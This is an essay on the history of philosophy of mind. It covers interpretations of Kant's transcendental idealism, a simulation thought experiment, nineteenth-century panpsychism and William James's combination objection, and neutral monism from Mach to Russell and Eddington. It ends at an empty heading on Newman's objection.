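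Stang thinks Kant's texts count against the crude view that a stone is just a bundle of perceptions, but allow a milder one. On the milder view, a stone exists partly because something independent of us appears to us, while its shape and size come entirely from the content of human experience. This view differs from Berkeley's, though less than Kant suggested.

### Jacobi's objection and the neglected alternative

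The milder view requires that something independent of us appears to us, and F. H. Jacobi, a German critic of Kant, objected to this. He remarked that he needed the thing in itself to get into Kant's system but could not stay in the system with it. Kant says that we know nothing about things in themselves, but also that they exist, are not in space or time, and affect our senses. Affecting something is a kind of causing, yet Kant insists that we can use the concept of cause to gain knowledge only of what we can experience.

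Kant's defenders reply that he allows us to *think* of things in themselves as causes and denies only that this is knowledge. They can add that saying what things in themselves are *not* is a modest claim. These replies remove the outright contradiction, but they don't explain why Kant was entitled to assert that things in themselves exist and affect us.

Jacobi also asked which object affects the walker's senses. If it is the thing in itself, the difficulty about causes returns. If it is the stone, then the stone helps to cause the experience that its own existence depends on. A defender can reply that the stone depends on the whole connected body of human experience and not on this one pain. But the walker's pain is part of that body of experience, so the dependence is still circular.

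Kant's argument for things in themselves also has a gap. He reasons that because space is the form of our perception, it is not a feature of things in themselves. But it could be both. Someone who wears blue-tinted glasses sees everything as blue, and some of the things may be blue anyway. Philosophers call this the neglected alternative. Guyer (2004), in *Kant, Immanuel (1724–1804)*, thinks that Kant did have an argument against it. Kant believed that the truths of geometry are necessary wherever they hold. If space also belonged to independent things, those truths would be necessary for our perceptions but might only happen to be true of the things. Guyer finds this claim about necessity dubious, and it looks even weaker now that physicists have found that the space around us is not Euclidean.

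Evolution could explain why our form of perception roughly matches the world, which may otherwise seem an incredible coincidence, since an animal that misjudges where the stones are will not do well. Kant would no doubt answer that evolution is a process in space and time, and therefore part of the appearances. Even so, he seems entitled to say only that we can't *know* whether things in themselves are in space. That is a much weaker claim than transcendental idealism, and it allows that a stone may be exactly where it seems to be.

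### One world or two

Objections like Jacobi's led some philosophers to reject the doctrine and others to look for a better reading of it. In 1966, P. F. Strawson took Kant to be describing two sets of objects, unknowable things in themselves and appearances that exist only in our experience. He thought this doctrine was a blunder, and that Kant's best arguments about experience did not depend on it.

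Henry Allison and others replied that there is only one set of objects, which we can consider in two ways. Kant often writes of "the same objects" as appearances and as things in themselves. On Allison's account, space and time are conditions an object must meet for creatures like us to know it. The stone is in space when we consider it as something we can know, but it need not be when we consider it more abstractly, as an object for any mind that has to be given its objects. On this reading, we are not missing anything, because there is no second stone behind the one we know.

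James Van Cleve objected that we can't change what a thing is like by considering it differently. If he is wearing shoes, considering him apart from them doesn't make him barefoot. Likewise, if we consider the stone apart from space, we shouldn't conclude that it isn't in space. Stang suggests that Allison means only that we can't *say* the stone is in space when we consider it this way. But someone who thinks that everything really is in space could agree with that. To preserve Kant's disagreement with such a person, Allison has to deny that things are any way at all apart from all points of view.

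Rae Langton, in 1998, thought that this loses Kant's sense that there is something about the world we shall never know. For her, things in themselves are substances with intrinsic properties, which they have regardless of anything else, and appearances are their relations to other things. Everything the walker learns about the stone is relational. Its hardness is its resistance to the toe, and its weight is the pull between it and the Earth. The walker never learns what the stone is like in its own right. Philosophers call this view Kantian humility. It explains how Kant can say that things in themselves exist and yet that we know nothing of what they are like. It fits less well with his denial that space is even a relation among things in themselves, though Langton replies that he meant only relations that follow from their intrinsic properties.

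Lucy Allais takes a middle course in *Manifest Reality* (2015), using colour as an example. Many philosophers think that the red of a rose is a property of the rose rather than a picture in the mind, but that we can't explain what red is without mentioning how things look to perceivers. On her reading, Kant holds that the same is true of everything we perceive in objects, including their shape.

Strawson's reading conflicts most with common sense, because it makes the stone depend on experience for its existence. Langton's conflicts least, since it allows that the stone was there before anyone came, that it caused the pain, and that it would have been there if no minds had ever existed. We merely don't know its inner nature, and few people have a confident opinion about that. Allais's reading keeps the stone public and independent of any particular perceiver, but requires us to accept about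 shape what most people would accept only about colour, if at all. Allison's lets us go on talking exactly as we did before, but requires us to deny that there is a way the world is regardless of how anyone considers it, which nearly everyone believes.

Kant said that he was opposing a common prejudice, and that the material world would vanish with the thinking subject. The easier a reading is for common sense to accept, the harder it is to reconcile with these passages. Its defenders can say, for example, that without us a stone would still exist and would only stop appearing. This reply is ingenious, but it isn't the most natural reading of Kant's claim about the material world.

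### A choice outside time

Kant also used the distinction to explain free will, and this conflicts more with common sense. He believed that human actions, like all events in time, follow necessarily from what came before. He also believed that we are responsible for them, and so could have acted otherwise. In his example, someone tells a malicious lie that causes much trouble. We can trace the lie to a bad upbringing and bad company, and given these causes it had to happen, but we still blame the liar. Kant thought we are right to, because the liar is also a thing in itself, and so is outside time and not subject to earlier causes. He didn't claim to prove this by theory, but he thought that we can consistently suppose it and that morality gives us reason to.

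A timeless choice is hard to picture. It can't come before the lie or after any deliberation, and the liar can't have second thoughts about it. If the lie followed from earlier events, some of them before the liar was born, the liar could have told the truth only if those events or the laws of nature had been different. Some readers nevertheless accept that timeless choices somehow determine what happens in the world we perceive.

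On Allison's less extravagant reading, we look for causes when we explain what people do, but we have to regard ourselves as free when we decide what to do. He doesn't think there is a further fact about which view is correct. Karl Ameriks objects that Kant treats things in themselves as more basic than appearances, so whether we are free at that level ought to have an answer. On the more literal reading it does, and the mind affects what the body does, as common sense requires, but the choice that has this effect is not one that the liar in Kant's example remembers making.

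### Kant in a computer simulation

Much of the resistance to transcendental idealism comes from the difficulty of imagining what the world would be like if it were true. In *Kant Meets Cyberpunk*, Schwitzgebel (2017) tries to supply an example from cyberpunk, science fiction in which people enter computer-generated worlds. He argues only that something like Kant's view *might* be true and leaves open whether his version is exactly Kant's.

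In the film *The Matrix*, people's bodies lie in warehouses while computers feed them the experience of an ordinary life. Someone on a dance floor in this virtual world could not find the warehouses by going north or south, because they aren't anywhere in the space of the dance floor. Things in a virtual world can also exist unperceived. There is a treasure chest behind a closed door in a game if players who opened the door would see one, even if nothing in the computer neatly corresponds to the chest.

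Next, Schwitzgebel supposes that the people in the virtual world have no bodies outside it and are themselves conscious programs. Their science covers only the objects they meet there, and however carefully they study those objects, they may never discover what the computer is like. But the computer still sits in a room, so something spatial underlies their world.

To get rid of that too, Schwitzgebel relies on Alan Turing's result that a very simple machine can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory. The machine needs only internal states, symbols, a tape to store the symbols on, and rules for what to do next. Hilary Putnam pointed out in the 1960s that none of these has to be material. So Schwitzgebel imagines an immaterial soul called Angel, whose states are moods and whose symbols are musical notes. Instead of using a tape, Angel remembers which note goes with which whole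 number. One rule might be that if Angel is 23 per cent happy and recalls a certain note, it replaces that note with another, becomes 52 per cent happy, and moves on to the next number. It stops when it reaches perfect happiness.

If Angel were running the program, the people in it would see meadows and clouds spread out in space, but nothing underlying their experience would have any size or position. Space would be real for them, and they could measure it, but it would be only the form in which they perceived a nonspatial reality. The case also fits Kant's suggestion that what appears to us as matter may, in itself, be what thinks, since Angel underlies both the meadow and the minds of the people lying in it.

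The case requires that programs can be conscious no matter what runs them, which many philosophers reject. Schwitzgebel admits that this assumption has odd consequences even without Angel, since a device marking a long strip of paper could then produce two people enjoying a summer afternoon. Someone may also object that if Angel's notes and moods reproduce every relation of nearness and distance, they *are* a space, whatever they are made of. Schwitzgebel replies that an idealist can define space partly by the experiences it produces in us, so a pattern nobody experienced spatially would not be space.

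The example departs from Kant in several ways. Time is still real, because Angel has to go from one mood to another. We know a great deal about Angel, whereas Kant thought we can know nothing of what things in themselves are like. And it may be only by chance that the people in the program can't find out about Angel, while Kant thought that no being with our kind of sensibility could know anything beyond appearances. So the example makes Kant's claim about space fairly easy to imagine, but helps less with his stranger claim about time.

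Kant thought his view protected us from doubts about the external world, and some philosophers say something similar about simulations. In *The Simulation Hypothesis*, Chalmers holds that we can't know we are not in a simulation, but that if we are, the objects around us are still real. *Kant, Manifest Realism, Weak Transcendental Idealism, and The Refutation of Digital Idealism* (Against Professional Philosophy, 2026) presents Robert Hanna's Kantian argument against a bolder idea, that we might be living in a simulation with nothing outside it. Hanna's Kant holds that the world we perceive is real and depends on minds only in a weak, counterfactual sense. Hanna's argument does not target Schwitzgebel's scenario, because Angel exists outside the simulation.

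Schwitzgebel finds the scenario less reassuring than Chalmers does. If we are in a simulation, we have little reason to assume it is large and lasting. Its makers might have wanted a small toy that runs for two hours, in which case there is no Europe and the sun won't rise tomorrow. He thinks transcendental idealists should share this worry, because they admit that they don't know what the world of appearances rests on. Kant did argue that our minds impose space, time and causal laws on experience, so that we could never experience a lawless world. But from this the walker could conclude only that experience will be orderly for as long as it lasts.

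## Nineteenth-century panpsychism and William James's objection

Kant thought that whatever appears to us as a stone might in itself be something that thinks, though nobody could know. In the nineteenth century a few scientists thought they had evidence about whether such things have minds. Gustav Fechner, a German physicist, believed that plants have souls and that the Earth is conscious. W. K. Clifford, an English mathematician, believed that every particle of matter comes with a tiny piece of what minds are made of. Both were panpsychists, since they thought mind or its ingredients existed throughout nature. Leibniz had already claimed that the world consists of perceiving monads, but he argued from what a simple substance must be like, whereas Fechner and Clifford argued from plants, planets and evolution. The American psychologist and philosopher William James wanted to agree with them,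 but he raised an objection that panpsychists are still trying to answer.

### Plants and the Earth

Fechner (1801–1887) taught physics at Leipzig and made his name by measuring electric currents. When he was about thirty-eight, overwork and an eye complaint from studying after-images brought on a breakdown that kept him out of active life for three years. When he suddenly recovered, he set out to spread the religious beliefs that he thought had saved him. He also continued his scientific work, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gustav Theodor Fechner*, he tried in his *Elemente der Psychophysik* (1860) to find precise laws relating the mental to the physical. He had already published *Nanna* (1848), about the inner life of plants, and *Zend-Avesta* (1851), about the heavens and the afterlife.

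In *A Pluralistic Universe* (1909), James affectionately retold Fechner's case that plants may have feelings. Fechner argued that plants might feel without nerves, just as a flute makes sound without the strings a violin needs. He added that we hardly feel our own digestion and breathing because the consciousness that goes with the brain eclipses them. A plant has no brain, so it may feel the light and its rising sap keenly. It can't run from the scythe or cry out, but he thought this showed only that its way of feeling differs from ours.

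The flute, which makes music without strings, is a good reply to anyone who thinks that nerves are obviously necessary for feeling. But a brick has no strings either and makes no music, so the flute is no evidence that plants feel. Fechner's evidence was that plants turn towards the light, close their flowers in the dark and respond to watering, all of which chemistry could account for. He might have replied that chemistry could also account for a dog's flinch. But a dog has a nervous system similar to ours, which makes the analogy with us much stronger.

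He reasoned about the Earth in a similar way. Our eyes don't sense what our skin feels, yet one consciousness includes both sensations. Fechner thought that your mind and mine are parts of the Earth's mind in the same way, that the Earth's mind is part of the solar system's, and so on up to God. If someone objected that a planet has no brain, he answered that fibres connect the parts of the brain that deal with sight and sound, and somehow we see and hear together. Living things on Earth have physical connections too, so perhaps the Earth needs no fibres. He thought it needs no legs either, and called them crutches for creatures who have to go looking for what the Earth already contains. He compared a person's death to the closing of one of the Earth's eyes, but thought the person's memories stay in the Earth's mind for ever.

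Many of Fechner's contemporaries thought his panpsychism was ridiculous. The botanist Matthias Schleiden called *Nanna* "repugnant" on scientific and aesthetic grounds, according to Harvard's Center for the Study of World Religions (2025). Materialists of the 1850s and 1860s called his speculations fantastic, and *Zend-Avesta* took fifty years to reach a second edition. Fechner blamed the habit, among ordinary people and scientists alike, of treating mind as a rare exception in nature. He described a spring walk on which it seemed clear to him that the Earth was an angel, and he wondered how people had come to think of it as a dry clod. He knew they would call this fantastic too, and tell him to look in a cabinet of minerals if he wanted to know more about the Earth.

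Fechner may have been right about the habit, but that doesn't show that it's a bad one, since people could have acquired it through long experience of stones that never do anything. His psychophysics long overshadowed his botany, which has recently found more sympathetic readers. Parovel (2026), in *G. T. Fechner (1848)*, returns to *Nanna* in a journal of plant science.

### Clifford's mind-stuff

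Clifford gave his view in an 1874 lecture, which opens *Body and Mind with Other Essays*. He thought the body was a machine that runs by itself on food, and that every step from a stimulus to a movement has a complete physical explanation. He said there was no more reason to believe that the mind adds a little energy in the brain, as some people supposed, than to believe that a sky-blue peacock with forty-five eyes in its tail lives on the far side of the moon. He held that feelings run alongside brain events and don't interfere with them.

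This left him with the question of when feelings first appeared. Cats have simpler brains than we do and presumably simpler minds, and organisms get simpler still as we go down to the amoeba. Clifford thought nobody could point to a place in the line of descent where something so unlike matter had come in, and he found so great a jump incredible. Since living things arose from inorganic matter, he couldn't stop at the amoeba. He concluded that something of the same nature as our consciousness, but inconceivably simple, goes along with every motion of matter. In his 1878 essay *On the Nature of Things in Themselves* he called it "mind-stuff".

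Clifford also held that what an observer perceives as someone's brain is, in itself, that person's consciousness. This view is close to Spinoza's, and it gives the walker who stubs a toe some reason to say that the pain made the leg move. The stone in the grass also consists of mind-stuff, and is there whether or not anyone sees it. But Clifford denied that the universe is conscious. In a brain, disturbances run along definite channels, and two that happen together become linked, so that one later triggers the other. Nothing like this happens in the space between the planets. Fechner had thought that any physical connection between creatures was enough for a larger mind. Clifford's standard seems more reasonable, since it at least comes from what we know about brains.

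### Does gradual change rule out a beginning?

Jarocki (2023), in *Three Kinds of Arguments for Panpsychism*, calls reasoning like Clifford's the continuity argument and sets it out in steps. Slightly simplified, they are:

1. Human beings have minds.
2. So do simpler creatures.
3. Any line between things that have minds and things that don't is arbitrary, or impossible to draw.
4. If so, it is best to assume that mind already exists at the most basic level of reality.
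5. Therefore it is best to assume that it does.

The fourth step is the doubtful one. Jarocki tests it by replacing mind with life. Human beings are alive, and so are bacteria, and any line between living and non-living things is arbitrary. By the same reasoning, the basic ingredients of matter must be alive. Scientists have found that they are not, so the reasoning is flawed. Similarly, a man who loses his hairs one at a time goes bald even though there may be no first moment at which he is bald.

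A panpsychist can reply that someone can be half bald, but it is hard to see what could lie halfway between feeling something, however faintly, and feeling nothing. James argued that even a very small consciousness would be something new in the world. He compared calling it small to the excuse of a girl in the novel *Midshipman Easy*, who says of her illegitimate baby that it was a very small one.

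But this may only show that consciousness began suddenly, and gradual causes can have sudden effects. In one of James's examples, blowing harder into a pipe makes the note louder until, at a certain force, it jumps up an octave. Similarly, nervous systems might have grown slightly more complicated with each generation until one began to feel.

To rule this out, the panpsychist needs a further principle, that nothing can come from what entirely lacks it. Bruentrup's *Emergent Panpsychism* bases a modern version of the case on this principle. Particles lack a table's solidity, but their physical properties make it intelligible how the solidity arises. He thinks no arrangement of wholly unfeeling things could make feeling intelligible in this way, just as no arrangement of purely abstract objects could produce a material one. The argument is serious, but anyone who accepts the principle can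 reach panpsychism without appealing to evolution. A materialist will also reply that life looked inexplicable until biologists explained it.

Jarocki similarly concludes that the argument works only if consciousness is a special case, which needs a separate argument. Chalmers asked in 1996 where consciousness would "wink out" on the way down from fish and slugs to thermostats, but Jarocki notes that Chalmers may only have wanted to make panpsychism seem less crazy.

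Clifford had a further problem, because consciousness has a beginning in his theory too. He wrote in 1878 only that the mental event accompanying each motion of matter "might be part of a consciousness", and a reviewer in The Spectator that January picked out his claim that there can be feeling without consciousness. If there can, then at some point feelings that belonged to nobody came to make up somebody's mind. Clifford could say that this was only a rearrangement of old materials, as when atoms came together to form the first brains, but James denied that feelings could be rearranged into a mind at all.

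### Twelve men and a sentence

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), James agreed that a consistent evolutionist should attribute some consciousness to the original atoms, but he argued that this would not explain how a single mind arises from them. In his example, twelve men are each told one word of a twelve-word sentence. No one thinks the whole sentence, however close together the men stand and however hard each thinks of his word.

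Kant criticised the "Achilles" argument, which was meant to prove from nearly the same example that a thinker must be a simple soul. James concluded from his example only that a thought of the whole sentence is not a collection of thoughts of the words.

An obvious objection is that brain cells send one another signals, while the twelve men just stand there. Suppose the men whisper their words along the row, so that the last man hears them all and thinks the sentence. James could accept this, because the other eleven have affected the twelfth and produced a new thought in one man. He believed that all real combination consists of units having a joint effect on something else. Muscle fibres pull together because they share a tendon. Water is the same hydrogen and oxygen atoms in a new position, and its "new properties" are their effects on other things, such as our skin, sugar and fire. A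 statue is a single thing only to someone looking at it. Feelings that added themselves up would have nothing else to act on jointly, and no observer to whom they appeared as one.

James also assumed that a feeling simply is the way it feels, though a stone may be different from how it looks. If a hundred feelings are put together, he argued, each stays what it was, "shut in its own skin". If a feeling that belongs to the whole group also appears, it is a hundred-and-first, and it can't be the other hundred because it feels like none of them. He compared the view that it is the other hundred to the mistake of thinking that a² + b² equals (a + b)².

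James's students protested that the taste of lemonade is obviously the taste of lemon plus the taste of sugar. He replied that lemonade contains lemon and sugar, but its taste is one new taste that resembles theirs. The philosopher Herbert Spencer had a better example. When taps follow one another at more than about sixteen a second, we hear a continuous tone, and Spencer inferred that the feeling of the tone consists of many little shocks of feeling. James pointed out that a rapid series of electric shocks to a frog's muscle produces one steady contraction, so the taps probably merge in the nerves, before there is any feeling. He also argued that if bits of mind could fuse on their own, they could do so even when an injury cuts the path between two parts of a brain. But the patient can no longer connect the words he hears with the rest of his ideas.

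James accepted that a unified feeling arises when many brain processes happen together, and he thought this happens all the time. But panpsychists attribute feeling to atoms so that nothing wholly new has to appear later. If the hundred-and-first feeling is new anyway, it could just as well have come from a hundred cells that felt nothing.

James had more trouble explaining what happens instead. He proposed that each state of consciousness goes with the activity of the whole brain, then noticed that, by his own argument about statues and water, a "whole brain" is only our name for a great many molecules. One master cell might receive the influence of all the others, but anatomists had found no such cell, and a cell has parts too. Positing a soul that the brain acts on seemed to him "the line of least logical resistance", but he left the soul out of his psychology and settled for recording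 which thoughts go with which brain states.

### The price of changing his mind

Nearly twenty years later, James told his audience at Oxford that his objection was "unfounded in principle". He had filled hundreds of sheets of paper with notes on the problem. He had also envied Fechner for never having thought of the objection, which ruled out larger minds too. If small feelings can't combine into a human mind, then by the same reasoning human minds can't combine into a mind of the Earth.

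James saw three ways out. He could bring back souls, give up the logic of identity, or accept that life is irrational. By the logic of identity he meant the rule that a thing is itself and nothing else, so that many experiences can't also be one. He now thought souls explained nothing. Saying that a soul combines our sensations was, he thought, like explaining why a man has lived eighty years by calling him an octogenarian. The French philosopher Henri Bergson held that concepts are practical tools for cutting up an experience that is really continuous. Encouraged by him, James gave up the logic "fairly, squarely, and irrevocably".

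He defended this by describing experience. Someone standing at a sparking electrical device hears it, smells the ozone, sees the sparks and feels the thrill all at once. If they shut their eyes, hold their nose and withdraw their hand, only the sound is left, and it seems to be the same sound as before. So a sensation can apparently exist both alone and as part of a larger experience. Even the briefest moment includes something just past and something about to come, so it is already many things in one.

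In 1890, James would have answered that there is one device but two feelings of sound, which resemble each other, as with the lemonade. He later changed his mind because he had come to trust how experience seems while we are having it over any analysis made afterwards, not because a new observation refuted this answer. He gives readers who don't share that trust little reason to abandon his earlier view.

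James had complained that idealist philosophers used logic to prove that a single mind includes everything, but ignored it when it counted against them. When he gave up the logic himself, he had to withdraw his own proof that such a mind is impossible. He still rejected the idea for other reasons, one being that a mind that included everything would be responsible for evil.

James may not have needed to give up ordinary logic. His examples of "the same amid the different" included a desk that he strikes with his hand while his listeners look at it, and a log that several men carry in turn. Ordinary logic has no difficulty with these, because one thing can stand in many relations. The contradiction comes from the premise that there is nothing more to a feeling than how it feels. A panpsychist could drop that premise and keep the logic, but would then have to say that a pain may be more than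 it feels like to the person who has it, which most people would find very hard to believe.

With the objection gone, James thought Fechner's conscious Earth a reasonable hypothesis and looked for evidence of larger minds. He pointed to cases of split personality, and to religious experiences in which people feel continuous with something wider that helps them. He suggested that we may be like pets in a library, who see the shelves and hear people talking but don't understand any of it. Even if he was right about those experiences, they would be evidence only that there are minds greater than ours, and not that the molecules in a stone have any feeling, as Clifford had tried to prove.

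## Neutral monism and the hidden nature of matter, 1886 to 1928

A few years before William James told his Oxford audience that small minds might combine after all, he proposed that nothing is mental or physical in itself. On this view, now called neutral monism, minds and material things consist of the same basic items, which are neither mental nor material. *Neutral monism* (Griffin, 1998) explains that mind and matter differ only in how these items are organised. Similarly, we can sort a pack of cards by suit or by number, and the seven of hearts belongs with both the hearts and the sevens without needing a separate ingredient for each.

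Spinoza's one substance is both extended and thinking, whereas the neutral monist's items are neither until we consider them as members of a group. The Austrian physicist Ernst Mach gave the first full version of this view in 1886, James the second in 1904, and the English philosopher Bertrand Russell the third. Russell also made the name "neutral monism" familiar.

### Mach's elements

Mach was about fifteen when he found Kant's *Prolegomena* in his father's library, and no other philosophy book ever impressed him as much. Two or three years later he decided that Kant's thing in itself was superfluous. One summer day, while he was outdoors, the world and his own self suddenly seemed to him to be a single mass of sensations. The only difference was that the sensations held together more firmly in the self.

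Mach argues in *The Analysis of Sensations* that his writing table is a fairly stable combination of colours, pressures, temperatures and so on, which he calls elements. The light on the table changes, it may get an ink stain or lose a leg, and a carpenter could replace it part by part, but Mach would still call it the same table. He thinks nothing would remain if we left out all of its features. We imagine that something would because we can leave out any one feature and still think of the table.

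In another example, a white ball looks yellow under a sodium lamp and red under a lithium lamp. Studying how its colour depends on the lamp is physics. The ball also looks yellow to anyone who takes santonin, a drug that affects colour vision, and studying how the colour depends on the eye and nerves is psychology. Mach thinks physicists and psychologists study the same kind of element but ask different questions about it. He calls an element a "sensation" only insofar as it depends on the observer's body.

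Mach's view leaves little room for the ordinary contrast between how things look and how they are. We say that a pencil in water looks bent but is really straight. Mach says that it is bent to the eye and straight to the touch, and that both are facts. For him, we go wrong only if we expect a pencil that looks bent to feel bent. This explains the mistake well enough, but most people think there is a further fact about what shape the pencil really is.

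Mach treats the self in the same way, as a combination of memories, moods and feelings attached to one body. He says that without a chain of memories connecting them, he would take the boy he used to be for somebody else. He thinks that when a person who sees green dies, all that happens is that green no longer occurs in that familiar combination. "The ego must be given up", he wrote. He thinks anyone who asks who *has* the sensations is falling back into the habit Mach wants to break.

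Mach had some respect for common sense. He thought that the ordinary person's belief in an outside world was a product of nature, and that every philosopher returns to it as soon as he has to deal with practical matters. His example is a professor who believes in theory that he alone exists, but still thanks the minister who gives him a medal.

### One room in two histories

James (1904), in *Does 'Consciousness' Exist?*, asks readers to look at the room they are sitting in. It seems to be both in space and in the reader's mind, and philosophers have long puzzled over how one thing can be in both. James answers that it can, just as one point can be on two lines where they cross. On his view, the room is a bit of "pure experience" where two histories cross.

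One of these is the history of the house. Carpenters and paperhangers worked on the room, it has stood for thirty years, someone pays rent for it, and it would take an earthquake or a gang of men to destroy it. The other is the reader's own life, in which the room follows a series of feelings and decisions and may never have appeared before. In that history the room costs no rent, and the reader can get rid of it by shutting their eyes. The bit of experience is a thing in the first history and a thought in the second.

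James argued that consciousness is not an ingredient of experience. Philosophers had hoped to separate it from what we are conscious *of*, as oil can be separated from the pigment in paint. James thought the distinction depended on context, just as the same paint is something for sale in a shop and part of a picture on a canvas. He admitted that it sounds absurd to deny that consciousness exists, since we obviously have thoughts, but he meant that "consciousness" is a name for the job of knowing and not for a kind of stuff.

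The objection William James took most seriously was that a fire is hot and a thought of a fire isn't, so they can't be the same sort of thing. He replied that an imagined fire has heat in it too, but the heat doesn't do anything. An imagined stick in an imagined fire burns or stays green as he pleases, while a real fire burns real sticks every time. We have learned to call the experiences with reliable effects "physical" and the others "mental".

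This is ingenious, but it works better for imagined things than for the room. James says that the room contains endless details still to discover, while the reader's state of mind contains few. If the two are one thing, it is hard to see how it can have both many details and few. A man can be tall beside one person and short beside another, but the number of details in a thing does not seem to depend on what is beside it.

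### A table seen from several places

Russell criticised neutral monism for years before he adopted it in 1918. He was impressed that psychologists were becoming more materialistic while physicists, after Einstein, were describing the world as a series of events instead of lumps of matter. He had also once thought he could distinguish a noise from his hearing of it by attending to his own experience, but now he could find only the noise.

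Russell (1921), in *The Analysis of Mind*, starts, like Mach, with a table. Suppose that Ana sits at one end of it, Ben stands at the door, there is a camera on a shelf, and nobody is in the far corner. There is a lamp in the room as well. Something connected with the table happens at each of these places, and so does something connected with the lamp:

| Place | Connected with the table | Connected with the lamp |
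|---|---|---|
| Ana's chair | a brown shape, wide at the near edge | a large white shade |
| The doorway, where Ben is | a low brown strip | a small white shade |
| The camera | a brown patch on the film | a white patch on the film |
| The empty corner | whatever a camera there would pick up | whatever a camera there would pick up |

Russell proposed grouping these happenings in two ways. Everything in the "table" column, together with the happenings at every other place that belong with them, makes up the table. Everything in Ana's row makes up her view of the world at that moment. Russell calls such a view a perspective, and a series of them over time a biography. Physicists are interested in the columns, and psychologists in the rows. The brown shape that Ana sees is in both the "table" column and her row, as the seven of hearts is in both the hearts and the sevens.

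The two groupings also explain a difference that everyone recognises. If Ben closes his eyes, the table disappears from his row and hardly anything else changes. If someone carries the table out, the whole column changes together. In the first case we say that something happened to Ben, and in the second that something happened to the table. (Russell's full definition is more complicated, because fog and coloured glasses also affect how things look. He corrects for this by considering how the appearances change as one gets closer to the object.)

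Russell didn't think the camera had a mind, though it has a row too. How a creature with a mind responds to something depends partly on its past experience. A walker who has stubbed a toe on a stone will look down next time, and the sight of the stone may remind them of the pain. Russell called this "mnemic causation", from the Greek word for memory, and thought it could probably be explained by changes in the nerves. He concluded that having a mind is a matter of degree, and depends mostly on the number and complexity of a creature's habits.

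### What common sense keeps and loses

Neutral monism does well on two of the three test questions. The walker's pain is both an event in her life and one of the events that make up her nervous system, so it can cause the hop without interfering from outside. The stone has no habits or memories, so it has no mind, and the view does not require particles that feel.

Russell's 1921 account fits common sense less well when it comes to the table. Most people think that Ana and Ben see different shapes because there is one table that they are both looking at. In Russell's account, the table doesn't cause its appearances, because it is the whole collection of them. He argued that nobody perceives a "real" table apart from its appearances, so even those who believe in one have to decide which appearances belong to it by seeing how these fit together. He thought we therefore lose nothing by keeping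 the collection and dropping the extra table. But this only shows that we don't need the extra table to sort the appearances. We might still need it to explain why they fit together so well, as Chalmers argued against Mill.

Russell accounts for unseen objects better than Mill does. Mill held that an unseen stone was only a possibility of sensation, whereas Russell held that something is actually happening in the empty corner, so the table is there when everyone has left. However, his view requires appearances that don't appear to anybody. Russell said that he used the word "appearance" only for brevity, and light does reach the corner. But he also thought that what happens there is the same sort of thing as the brown shape that Ana sees, and few people think there is anything like that in an empty room.

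The self also becomes a collection of events. Russell thought "I think" was misleading, and that it would be better to say "it thinks in me", as we say "it rains here". Ana is roughly the series of events in her biography, and her thoughts are parts of her instead of things that belong to her. If thoughts and sensations come first and a person is built from them, it seems there could be an ache that was nobody's, though most people would say that an ache must be somebody's. Mach came close to accepting such sensations when he suggested that those of the lowest animals hardly have a definite owner.

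### Are the neutral items really mental?

The most common objection to all three versions is that the items aren't neutral. Mach's elements are colours and sounds, which he often calls sensations, and James's word is "experience". Critics from Lenin in 1909 to Chalmers in 1996 have suspected that neutral monism is idealism under a new name. Even Russell complained that "pure experience" showed the lingering influence of idealism. He thought experience had to be one of the things we build out of the neutral items.

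The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Neutral Monism* (2005) sets out the reply that Mach, James and Russell shared. Philosophers used to think that seeing a red patch consists of a person, an act of seeing, and the patch. The neutral monists denied that there was any such person or act. That leaves only the red patch, and there is nothing especially mental about red. The patch becomes somebody's sensation only by being related in the right way to other items, such as that person's memories.

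This works fairly well for red, since most people already think that red is out there on the tomato. It works much less well for pain. If we take away the person and the feeling, it is hard to believe that a neutral hurt is left over. Chalmers objects more generally that no arrangement of qualities guarantees that anyone is *aware* of them. Neutral monists reply that being aware of a red patch is just being a bundle in which the patch has the right effects. James's twelve men are a problem for this reply. If one item is a brown shape and another is the sound of a clock, it isn't obvious why relations between them should amount to someone who both sees and hears.

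The neutral monists' second reply is that most of the items are outside anybody's mind. But if those items are like our sensations, the world is full of colours that nobody sees, and if they aren't, we need some other way to know about them. Russell took up this problem in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927).

### What physicists find out

By then Russell had given up the idea that people see parts of the table itself. Ana sees a wide brown shape and Ben a narrow one, and if both are parts of the table, the table must have conflicting features. Edwin Holt, an American follower of James, accepted that conclusion and called nature "a seething chaos of contradiction". Russell instead placed the shapes in the brains of Ana and Ben, where they don't conflict. On this view, the table is a separate group of events that leads, through a chain of causes, to what they see. This restores the ordinary belief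 that the table causes its appearances, but we then have to infer what the table is like.

Russell thought we could infer only the structure of the physical world. Two collections have the same structure if we can pair off their members so that the relations match. A gramophone record and the music it plays have the same structure because each difference in the sound goes with a difference in the groove, even though the groove isn't loud or sad. Russell assumed that differences in our perceptions go with differences in their causes in the same way, so we can learn from our perceptions how outside events are arranged, but not what those events are like in themselves. He remarked that a blind person could learn the whole of physics, so what only sighted people know about colour is not part of it.

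When physicists say that a table has a mass of twenty kilograms, they mean, roughly, that it takes a certain force to accelerate it and that it attracts other bodies to a certain degree. Force and acceleration are also a matter of how one thing affects another. *Notes to Neutral Monism* (Stubenberg 2016) quotes Chalmers as saying that physics gives us the "mass role" but not the property that plays that role.

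Arthur Eddington, the English astronomer whose eclipse observations had made Einstein famous, took up the idea in *The Nature of the Physical World* (1928). He began by saying that he had two tables, one solid and coloured, the other mostly empty space with electric charges rushing about in it. Later he described an examination question about an elephant sliding down a grassy hillside. To answer it, a student replaces the elephant with two tons, a reading on a weighing machine, and the hillside with an angle of sixty degrees, a reading on another instrument. The answer, in seconds, is a reading on a watch. Eddington concluded that physicists connect readings with one another and never learn what lies behind them.

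Russell and Eddington both thought our own brains were an exception. Someone's brain is a physical object whose structure a physiologist can describe, but its owner also has the experiences that go on in it. So we know something about what events are like in themselves, but only in our own case. Russell held that we don't know what they are like elsewhere. Eddington thought that, since the only inner nature we have ever met is conscious, it was silly to suppose that the rest of the world is of some other kind and then to wonder where consciousness came from. He wrote that "the stuff of the world is mind-stuff", using Clifford's word.

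Eddington's guess about all matter rests on a very unusual sample. Brains are a tiny part of the universe, and they differ from stones in ways that seem relevant to whether a thing has feelings. Some philosophers also deny that matter has a hidden nature, because they think reality consists only of structure. The usual reply is that relations need something to relate, which sounds right but is hard to prove.

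Russell's caution causes a problem for his theory. If we know nothing about the inner nature of events outside our heads, we don't know that they are neutral. They might be mental, as Eddington thought, or they might deserve to be called physical. In the 1940s Russell described himself as increasingly materialistic, and in 1958 he said that mental and physical events differ only in how we come to know them.

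### Newman's objection

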